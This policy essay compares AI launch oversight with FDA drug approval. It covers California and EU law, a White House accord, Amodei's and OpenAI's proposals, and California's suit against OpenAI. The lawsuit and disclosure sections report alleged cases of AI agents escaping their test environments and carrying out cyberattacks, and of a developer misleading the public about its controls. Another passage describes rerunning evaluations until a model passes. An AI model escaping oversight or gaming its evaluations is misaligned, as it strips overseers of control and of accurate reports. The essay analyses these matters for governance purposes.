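Evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they test. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan sees this as a possible conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026). An evaluator whose findings delay a client's launch may not get the next contract.

Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that California passed in September 2026 to deal with such problems. Starting in 2029, Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register. Auditors may not take a job if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject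 of the audit at the client company in the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports for at least ten years.

The rule on financial interests will be hard to apply. An auditor's fee is a financial interest, so a strict reading would exclude every auditor a developer pays, while a loose one would not address Bauer-Kahan's worry.

SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of independent verification organisations with state credentials. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, but one allows an audit to reduce a company's legal liability for harm its AI causes. This is a useful incentive if auditors are strict, but otherwise developers will look for the most lenient one and get legal protection without much scrutiny. Newsom has ordered agencies to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. For now, neither law can stop a launch or punish a developer for going without an audit.

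### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives a public authority more power. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, poses a systemic risk. The model's provider must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and dates from July 2025. A company that signs its safety chapter writes its own framework, defines risk levels in advance, and agrees to release a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. By the time the model goes on the market, the company must give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a report on its tests and the reasons for that judgement. In most cases the code also calls for an independent outside evaluation.

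The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, so the launch goes ahead by default. But since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act. It can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, and ask the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, 3% is $600 million.

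Unlike the American states, the EU can keep a model off its market. But a report that arrives on launch day leaves the Commission no time to block the release, so it is more likely to withdraw a model that Europeans are already using.

### What the White House Accord adds

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results.

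The Accord has no penalties and no agency supervises it, though Trump called it "morally binding". It doesn't name the auditors or set technical standards for them. The outside auditor assesses whether the company's controls work as intended, not whether a model has crossed a release threshold, so a company could pass the audit and then launch a model that it should have held back.

The Accord has still had some effect. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) and said the work would support its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But OpenAI was also under pressure from the Hugging Face attack and had promised something similar before the Accord, so the Accord probably wasn't the only reason for the agreements.

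A public promise can also have legal consequences that its signatories didn't intend. If a company tells customers it follows the Accord but doesn't, a state could try to treat the statement as deceptive. California is now testing a similar argument against OpenAI.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, the first state suit over the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53, although an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another law.

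According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. California alleges that the company removed safeguards during testing, broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. If the state wins on this point, developers will be liable for misleading safety statements under ordinary consumer law, even in states without an AI statute.

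The older laws also offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The civil penalties look small by comparison. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, though it could be much higher if the court counted every misleading statement separately.

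OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company points to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it has published. No court has ruled on the allegations.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives some idea of what outsiders can learn with legal powers. The state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The lawsuit is about testing, so it won't settle whether a court would enforce a release threshold.

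The investigation also had limits. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and that the company discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. If both allegations are true, the attorney general had trouble getting the facts from the company's files and staff, and a private auditor without subpoena power might do worse.

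### Complying with a weak framework

The main objection to these laws is that a developer can comply with them by promising very little. SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, but it doesn't prescribe particular standards, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out. Larch could promise to hold back a model only if the model breaks into all twenty test networks, and then follow its framework.

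A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises may encourage weaker promises. A company that commits to a firm number can be fined if it launches a model that violates the limit, but it faces almost no such risk if it says only that "we will consider the results carefully." In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which is consistent with this concern. But the change also made it easier for Anthropic to keep up with its competitors, which explains the timing at least as well.

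Defenders reply that the first frameworks don't have to be good. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. Once frameworks are public, anyone can compare them and ask why one company would release a model that another would hold back. Test and incident reports then show legislators where the frameworks failed. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 should not be "the final chapter".

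Stricter rules are following. Illinois has required the kind of independent audit that California dropped. On 18 November 2026, less than 14 months after SB 53 became law, Newsom published recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also order a shutdown in an emergency. Baseline standards would answer much of the objection, because a company could no longer set its own as low as it liked.

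Disclosure may not have produced the evidence for these proposals. The proposals followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments. OpenAI says it learned of the best-known one from Hugging Face, the victim, and independent researchers discovered some of the others before the companies disclosed them. The reporting system under SB 53 has had little chance to add public evidence, because individual incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the first annual summary, which will be anonymised and aggregated, isn't due until 2027. So far, legislators seem to have learned more from accidents and investigations than from the companies' filings.

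Newsom's recommendations are not yet law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Wiblin thinks AI systems might be able to do essentially all the work of developing their successors as soon as the summer of 2027, and that any rules meant to slow this down must be in place within nine months. On that timetable, audits that begin in 2028 would miss the launches that matter most. If progress is slower and early failures are recoverable, legislators will have several years of frameworks, audits and incident reports to learn from before the stakes get that high.

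## The case for government approval before launch

The laws of California, New York, Illinois and the EU let a developer launch a model without first getting government approval. If approval were required before launch, Larch, the invented developer, would have to wait for its rerun, however badly it wanted to launch on 1 March.

### Why permission might have to come first

Some harms can't be undone. If someone uses a model to make a dangerous virus, the virus will still exist after the model is withdrawn. Fines and recall orders suit harms that a company can repair or pay for, but the worst harms that developers test for can't be fixed in either way.

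The developer also has a financial reason to take risks that the public would refuse. Suppose Larch would earn an extra $200 million by launching now instead of after two more months of safety work, and that launching now carries a 1% chance of an accident that causes $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, five times the gain. But if Larch is worth $10 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $100 million. If it cares only about money, it will launch, and raising the fine wouldn't deter it because it couldn't pay.

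Real executives care about more than money, and the largest developers have much more to lose than Larch. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its stock market listing, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a post on a conservative blog that is hostile to the company. Anthropic could in principle pay for a $100 billion accident, but probably not for a pandemic.

Competition makes this worse. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. If the law stops every developer at the same threshold, a careful company no longer loses ground to competitors by stopping. The law also binds companies that would never have stopped voluntarily. Amodei argues that even if most developers are completely safe, "the defection of one company" is enough to endanger the public, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO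 names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

This last argument probably appeals most to developers. But it holds only for competitors the law applies to, and a national law doesn't apply to all of them.

### Earlier proposals

In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* proposed an international authority that could inspect AI systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. The model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The authority would cover only projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, so smaller companies and open-source projects would not need licences or audits. That same year, Amodei asked a Senate committee for a testing and auditing regime, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

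Anthropic then supported state laws that require disclosure, but by June 2026 Amodei thought these were no longer enough. He wrote that frontier models should go through technical testing, as aeroplanes do, and that the release of any model that fails should be "blocked or reversed", as Turan (2026) reports in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*.

At the same time, Anthropic published a framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that would give the government legal authority to "block or deter" deployments that risk catastrophe. The four risks it covers are biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. Penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Developers would also have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of their tests and risk reports.

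"Block or deter" covers two different powers. Blocking a launch prevents the harm, but deterrence may only mean a financial penalty afterwards, which doesn't help with a company in Larch's position. Anthropic suggests that policymakers could start with a lighter approach and adapt it as models become more capable and evaluators more experienced. This is sensible if there is time to tighten the rules before a dangerous model arrives.

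### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published what he called "an early outline" of a federal law. It has five parts, which Stanton and Hot Air describe in some detail:

1. Developers would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or deploying one internally, as well as before release. They would disclose serious incidents publicly and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
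2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test frontier models for risks to do with biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government could block a release, a training run or an internal deployment that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, who could be officials or staff of licensed private organisations.
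4. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
5. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, along with the safety and security measures required at each. It would block the training or deployment of models that were too capable for the measures in place.

The last of these, the pacing rule, goes further than the testing rule, which requires officials to conclude that a particular model is unacceptably dangerous before blocking it. The pacing rule would let them block a model that posed no imminent danger because its developer's safeguards had fallen behind its abilities. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. He names the AI safety body within NIST, the US standards agency, as a candidate for the job.

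A power to block a launch falls slightly short of prior approval, because the launch goes ahead if the agency does nothing. Mandatory testing brings the two closer, but only if the law also bars a launch until the testers have finished. A bill based on Amodei's outline would have to include that bar explicitly, because otherwise models would launch whenever a slow or understaffed agency failed to act in time.

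Amodei also wants officials to follow "a well-defined administrative process" when they decide to block a model, so that they can't do so arbitrarily or in secret. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would have given Anthropic specific grounds to respond to when the export order took Claude Fable 5 off the market.

Companies would stay liable for harm even if they complied with the new law, and states could pass stricter rules. Zvi strongly agrees with both points. The liability rule matters because approval could otherwise protect developers from liability. A developer that had narrowly passed the agency's test would then have little reason to investigate a risk the test had missed.

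Zvi is less sure that risk assessments and audits would have any force. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53 alongside its own policy, and he takes this as a sign that a company can write one document for the law and another that it actually uses. He doesn't see how to specify a risk report that would be hard for an unwilling developer to game. Requiring approval helps a little, because officials can then send back a bad report instead of merely receiving it, though they still have to recognise that it's bad.

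### What OpenAI proposed on the same day

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They therefore want a shared limit on how far AI can surpass people. The limit could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve.

They suggest measuring capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, one word or piece of a word at a time. It is the inverse of the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to what actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model was about as unsure as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. At the first threshold, the test for going further would focus on monitorability, or whether people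 can still follow what a model is doing.

A shared number would be useful to a regulator, and Amodei welcomed OpenAI's decision to publish its figures. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports large problems with them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its figures on internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

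The bigger difference between the two essays is who decides. Amodei wants a law and an agency. Altman and Brockman want shared standards among developers and say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they give governments no specific role. They also don't say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that ignored it. As it stands, their threshold would bind a developer only as long as the developer agreed to it. Their essay is vaguer on enforcement than OpenAI's 2023 proposal.

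### What governments can stop today

The US government can test models before release only if developers let it. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for voluntary government access to models and did not require developers to get approval, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New*. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models with their developers' agreement and can't block a launch. The EU can order a model off its market but doesn't approve models beforehand.

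Private testers have no more power. Albert Ziegler leads a team at the security company XBOW that tests unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. He says testers can find and record a risk the developer missed, which forces the developer to make an informed decision, but they have no veto. His account appears in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report.

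Amodei often compares his proposals to bank supervision, where government examiners work inside large banks. Commenting on his September proposal, Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law scholar at the University of Wyoming, told CNBC that those examiners can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth, force management changes and in extreme cases close it. She considers evaluators who can only investigate and report fundamentally different. Amodei's November outline addresses much of her objection by adding a government power to block, although the evaluators still wouldn't hold that power.

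It is uncertain whether Congress will create such a power. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader has promised comprehensive AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything Congress passes, and that Congress is unlikely to have the votes to override it.

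### Who would write the rules

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. The most common complaint is regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of their regulator or use its rules against competitors. People who want strict rules make this complaint too. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

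David Sacks, the former White House AI czar who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, makes the most specific version of the charge. A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Sacks says current frontier models use about 10²⁷, which puts the threshold at 1% of the real frontier. California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶. He adds that a start-up that trains an open model above the bill's threshold a little further would presumably take on all the bill's duties, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean opinion piece that shares his suspicions.

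Sacks is right that 10²⁵ no longer describes the frontier. But Anthropic's June framework also had a financial condition, and applied only to companies with more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. If the draft bill keeps that condition, a start-up can train on an open model of any size and have no obligations under it until it becomes a large company. If the bill drops it, Sacks has a good point, and Congress could fix the problem by restoring the condition or raising the threshold to 10²⁶ or 10²⁷. Sacks said in October that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). His objection is about where to set the threshold, so it mostly doesn't weaken the case for approval.

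A size condition doesn't remove established companies' advantage. Hill notes that continuous supervision is expensive for banks and tends to favour the large ones that can afford it. A newcomer to frontier AI would face the same problem once it became a serious competitor. Thresholds based on capability burden newcomers less than duties based on computing power, because a company with a weak model doesn't cross them. But once it catches up, it has to pay for the same safeguards out of a smaller income. And if every company has to slow down equally, the leading company keeps its lead.

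Critics also worry about who would do the testing. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative points out that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation co-founded by Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky, who defended revisable company promises in 2024, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister. The magazine also reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years.

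METR's connection is indirect and doesn't show that its findings are wrong. A contract worth an average of $200 million a year is a more ordinary and more serious conflict. But both cases count against the current practice of letting developers choose and pay their evaluators. Under prior approval, a public agency could run the tests itself, or assign a licensed tester and collect the fee from the developer. Public testers can be captured too. Hill says bank supervisors have failed to prevent major bank failures and that critics often accuse them of being too close to the banks.

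Politicians may be a greater danger than companies. A government that can block any frontier model can also delay one from a company that has annoyed it, or approve an ally's without proper scrutiny. Anthropic says its framework includes safeguards against misuse of this power. Published thresholds and court review would help, but they'd work slowly, and a developer a few months ahead of its rivals would gain little from winning in court after a year.

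### Queues and foreign competitors

Sacks expects approval to be slow as well as captured. In August he called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, notorious for their queues. He said that drug and aviation regulators take years to approve new products and that China would win if AI developers had to wait that long, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

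Amodei makes a similar complaint about governments in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He uses the comparison to urge politicians to start now, but such slowness also makes governments seem poorly suited to deciding launch dates.

The length of the queue depends on what needs approval. A separate two-month review of each of Google's four Gemini 4 models would have been a serious obstacle this autumn. A law could instead require approval only when a model crosses a new capability threshold, and let that approval cover smaller or slightly improved versions. The agency would then handle a few large cases a year. Someone would have to check that the improvements really were slight, since a little further training can add dangerous abilities.

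Delaying a launch also harms people, because every week without a tool like GPT-6 Cyber leaves software flaws open to attackers. An agency that gets blamed for disasters but not for delays will tend to be too cautious. A legal deadline for its decisions would limit that caution, at the risk of letting some models through by default.

Foreign competition is harder to deal with. An American law would bind American developers, but Chinese companies have released new flagship models with downloadable weights nearly every month this year. Hot Air reports that one of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on an index of model performance. Congress could forbid American companies to sell access to an unapproved foreign model, but anyone can copy the weights once they are online.

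Amodei replies that the United States should slow China down at the same time. He wants to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off Chinese access to foreign data centres, protect American models from theft, and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's. If these measures preserve a lead of several months, American regulators can spend several weeks on a review without using up the lead. If the lead is as small as that index suggests, a review delays the arrival of a dangerous ability only briefly. But one index is weak evidence, because two models with similar scores on general tests can differ greatly in their ability to attack a network.

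An agreement with China would be a better answer, but none is close. When Amodei published an essay in September calling for a slowdown, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. Still, China's AI safety framework warns that AI is speeding up its own improvement, so the two governments share at least one of the worries behind Amodei's proposal.

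### Approving without an agreed standard

An aviation regulator can check an aircraft against detailed written requirements, but no equivalent list exists for frontier models. Ziegler says that outside tests can show whether a model can perform a dangerous task, but that judging a whole system may require access to its tools, permissions, safety controls and logs. Even then, he warns, a serious risk may appear only under a combination of conditions that no tester tried. Altman and Brockman concede that interpreting any shared standard will take some judgement.

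This is a serious objection to a simple pass mark, but a weaker one to government approval in general. Companies already decide without an agreed standard whether the models they want to sell are safe enough, as OpenAI did when it released Astra. Moving the decision to an agency doesn't improve the evidence, but it puts someone who gains nothing from the launch in charge of deciding what to do when the evidence is unclear.

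The drawback is that an agency's mistakes apply to everyone. If its test misses a danger, every developer can pass it and cite the approval. This is a good reason for an agency to publish its tests and revise them often, much as Karnofsky wants companies to do with their promises.

Some critics think that no agency should be able to approve the most powerful systems. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams. Amodei rejects a ban because he believes such systems can be built safely and fears that authoritarian states would build them first. If he is wrong about safety, a well-run approval process would have much the same effect as a ban, because no developer could show that its safeguards were good enough. This would work only if the agency were willing to keep refusing some of the richest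 companies in the world.

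## How drug regulation makes a safety finding stop a launch

Since 1962, Congress has required companies to get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug in the United States. For the previous 24 years, a company could start selling if the FDA failed to object in time. The agency's history therefore shows how each rule affects a launch that a company badly wants.

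### Thalidomide and the 60-day clock

The earlier law followed a mass poisoning. A company called Massengill sold a medicine without testing whether it was toxic, and 107 people died. According to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, the company's only offence was calling the product an elixir, a name reserved for solutions made with alcohol. In 1938 Congress began requiring companies to apply to the FDA before selling a new drug.

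A drug application took effect automatically on the sixtieth day after filing. The FDA could postpone that date to the 180th day at most. It had to give notice and hold a hearing before refusing an application. The Seventh Circuit Court of Appeals describes these rules in *Durovic v. Richardson* (1973).

In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the month before, because her supervisors expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review. In an account published by the FDA, Kelsey recalls that reviewers were reminded of every application on its 59th day, because forgetting an application had the same effect as approving it. She understood that one drug had been approved this way.

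Kelsey thought the evidence was poor. Merrell had submitted about thirty doctors' reports, many of them closer to testimonials than to studies. In early 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about painful nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time. If a few months of the drug could do that to an adult, nine months of exposure might harm a fetus, so the FDA asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. It was unwilling to do another study but offered to put a warning on the label.

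She could hold the drug back because an incomplete application did not count as filed. She found this one incomplete several times, and each time the 60 days started again, according to the historian John Swann in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024). Merrell was frustrated because it considered sedatives a seasonal product and had hoped to start selling the drug by Christmas 1960. By late 1961 it was about to miss a second Christmas.

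On 30 November 1961 Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide over a possible link to birth defects. The news surprised Kelsey, who had objected to the drug because nobody had shown that it was safe. If the FDA had needed proof of harm to refuse approval, it would probably have had to approve the drug a year earlier. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

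The result depended a lot on the reviewer. Merrell's contact man, Joseph Murray, was used to long lunches with FDA staff at a time when "everything just kind of got passed", in the words of the historian Cheryl Warsh in Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*. Kelsey's method also had a legal weakness. The Seventh Circuit upheld the use of incompleteness findings in 1973, in a case about another drug, but noted that by 1961 a company could insist that the FDA file a disputed application. Filing would have started the review clock, so a more aggressive applicant could have forced the FDA to hold a hearing or let the drug through.

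The FDA also didn't keep thalidomide entirely away from Americans, because the law then let companies give unapproved drugs to qualified doctors for research. Kelsey believed that only the thirty or forty investigators on Merrell's list had it. After the withdrawal, she learned that Merrell had given it to far more doctors to publicise it, telling them that it would soon be on the market and that they needn't bother much about records. An AI developer could do something similar by calling a broad launch a research preview.

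In October 1962, Congress changed the default so that a company can't sell a new drug unless an approval is in effect. Under the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, the company also has to show that the drug works, not only that it is safe. The FDA has 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing. If the agency misses that deadline, the drug stays off the market.

### From the first trial to the pharmacy

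Before testing a drug on people, a company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and its plan for the trial. This is the first of several reviews a drug now goes through, and it still uses the old default, so the trial may begin 30 days later unless the FDA objects. That default is easier to justify for a trial than for a sale, because a trial exposes a limited number of people, who have usually consented and whom doctors monitor.

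The FDA objects by imposing a clinical hold, an order to delay or suspend a trial. It can do so at any time if it finds an unreasonable risk to participants, but it must give its reasons in writing. If the company asks the FDA to lift the hold, the agency must answer within 30 days. A hold can cover every trial of the drug or only some, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018). It bars the company from giving anyone the drug in a trial that hasn't started and from adding participants to one already under way.

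The FDA's power to stop a trial comes from the clinical hold order. *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), in the Code of Federal Regulations, describes other FDA comments on a trial as "solely advisory". An outside evaluator who tells an AI developer about a worrying result is in the same position as an FDA official without a hold order.

After the trials, the company applies for approval. The FDA first takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. The 180-day review period then begins, and the company and the FDA can agree to extend it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications* lets the company complain to an ombudsman if the FDA is slow, but the company can't start selling the drug.

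The burden of proof is on the drug company. The FDA may refuse a drug if tests show it is unsafe, if they fail to show it is safe, or if there is too little information to tell. The same rule would have kept Larch, the fictional AI developer, from launching on 1 March with its rerun unfinished, because the five attempts that ran out of computing allowance would have been grounds for refusal.

When the FDA won't approve an application as it stands, it sends a complete response letter. The letter must list all the specific deficiencies the agency has identified and, when possible, suggest how to fix them. The company can then fix the problems and reapply, withdraw, or ask for a hearing. Reapplying starts another review of two or six months, depending on how the FDA classifies the new application. Since 1962, delay has no longer worked in the company's favour. If the company does nothing, it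 counts as having agreed to extend the review, and after a year the FDA may treat the application as withdrawn.

A company has 60 days to appeal a formal refusal in federal court. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, the refusal stays in force during the appeal unless the court orders otherwise, and the court must accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. Judges therefore mostly check whether the agency acted lawfully and had enough evidence, and they don't decide for themselves whether the drug is safe.

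Selling a drug without approval can lead to prosecution. The makers of Krebiozen, a supposed cancer treatment, sued after the government notified them that it might report them to a federal prosecutor. They claimed that the drug was exempt or that old applications had taken effect automatically. The Seventh Circuit ruled against them. It asked whether experts generally recognised the drug as safe for treating cancer and whether an approved application existed, so it did not have to decide whether Krebiozen worked. An earlier criminal trial had ended in acquittal because, according to one of the makers, the government could not prove what was in the ampoules. Proving that a company sold a product without permission is much easier than proving that the product was bad, and the same would be true of an AI model.

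The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval after a hearing if new evidence shows that the drug is unsafe or if the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact. If there is an imminent danger to public health, the health secretary can suspend the approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards, but may not delegate the decision to suspend. Kelsey remembered withdrawal as a tedious procedure, which is one reason she wanted every problem resolved before approval.

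### Fixing the rules before the results

A company that chooses its test after seeing the data can usually find one that its product passes. Drug law deals with this partly by letting the company and the FDA agree in writing on a trial's design and size in advance. Once testing begins, the FDA can't change the agreement unless the company consents in writing or a senior official finds that a substantial scientific issue has come up. The official must document the issue and offer to meet the company. Under such an agreement, Larch could not have raised its threshold from ten break-ins to twelve the day before launch.

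Under FDA regulations, a trial's written plan should also describe how the researchers will analyse the results. The plan and the final report should make clear whether the researchers fixed the number of participants beforehand or based it on an interim analysis, which examines the results before the trial ends.

Researchers have good reason to look at the results early, because the trial should stop if the drug is killing people. But each look is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a drug is harmless and a single look has a 5% chance of wrongly suggesting harm. With five looks at separate sets of patients, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. In a real trial, each look includes the patients from earlier looks, so the chance is lower. For five evenly spaced looks it is about 14%, still nearly three times the 5% the researchers intended.

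The solution is a stopping boundary, a stricter limit for each look that the researchers set before the trial. To keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5% over five looks, they can test at about 1.6% each time. Suppose a trial gives the drug to one group and a dummy pill to another of equal size, and 100 participants have died by the third look. A split of 61 deaths in the drug group and 39 in the other would happen by chance less than 4% of the time, so it would count as a danger sign under an ordinary 5% test. But it would not cross the boundary, which at that look requires 63 deaths against 37. The researchers could also make the boundary very strict early on and looser later, or accept more false alarms to catch a real danger sooner, as long as they decide before they know which group has more deaths.

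Companies often have an independent monitoring committee apply the boundary. Its members see the deaths in each group, but the people running the trial do not. The committee has no product to launch, and the company can't dispute death counts it hasn't seen. If the committee can only recommend stopping, the company could in theory carry on, but the FDA can still impose a clinical hold.

Checking a drug trial's data too often may stop a harmless drug. In AI testing, repeated tests may do more harm through the opposite error, because a developer that reruns a test until it gets a good score may release a dangerous model. Suppose a model is over the threshold but has a 20% chance of scoring below it on any one run. Over five independent runs, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once. A developer could report that run accurately and still mislead readers. A release threshold therefore needs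 a rule, made in advance, about how many runs to do and how to combine their results.

### What outsiders can check

Such a rule is only useful if outsiders can find out about the runs that went badly. Drug companies are also tempted to leave out failed trials, and the law makes this harder by requiring them to register trials in a public database. A drug application must come with a certification required by the law that governs the database. The U.S. Code also requires consent forms to tell participants that information about their trial has been or will be entered in the database, so hundreds of people outside the company may know that a trial exists.

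The FDA can also refuse an application if the company omits, without explanation, a study it sponsored or won't let officials inspect relevant records. These two rules would be easy to copy for AI. A developer would have to list every run of a declared test, including runs it considered faulty, and an inspector could compare the list with the developer's computing logs. Registering each checkpoint would help connect the runs to the model the developer wants to ship.

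When the FDA refused a drug, people in the United States mostly relied on whatever the company chose to announce about the reasons. Companies maintained that complete response letters were part of a confidential process, according to Clinical Informatics News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015). The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, has to publish its reasons for refusing a drug.

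In a 2015 *BMJ* study, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA, who could read the confidential letters, compared 61 of them from August 2008 to June 2013 with the companies' press releases (Karst and Torrente, *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, 2015). The press releases matched only 14% of the FDA's stated reasons (The Pharma Letter, *BMJ study shows pharma companies routinely fail to publicly acknowledge reason*, 2015). In 18% of cases the company issued no press release, and in another 21% the release contained nothing that matched the letter (BioCentury, *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters*, 2015), so in about two cases out of five the public learned none of the FDA's reasons from the company.

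A press release is too short to repeat every technical complaint, but some omissions are harder to excuse. AJMC's *Should FDA's Complete Response Letter Be Public Knowledge* reports that seven letters raised concerns about deaths among participants, and only one press release mentioned them. The researchers worked for an agency with a view on whether to publish the letters, so how they matched the statements deserves some caution, although a count of seven against one leaves little room for interpretation.

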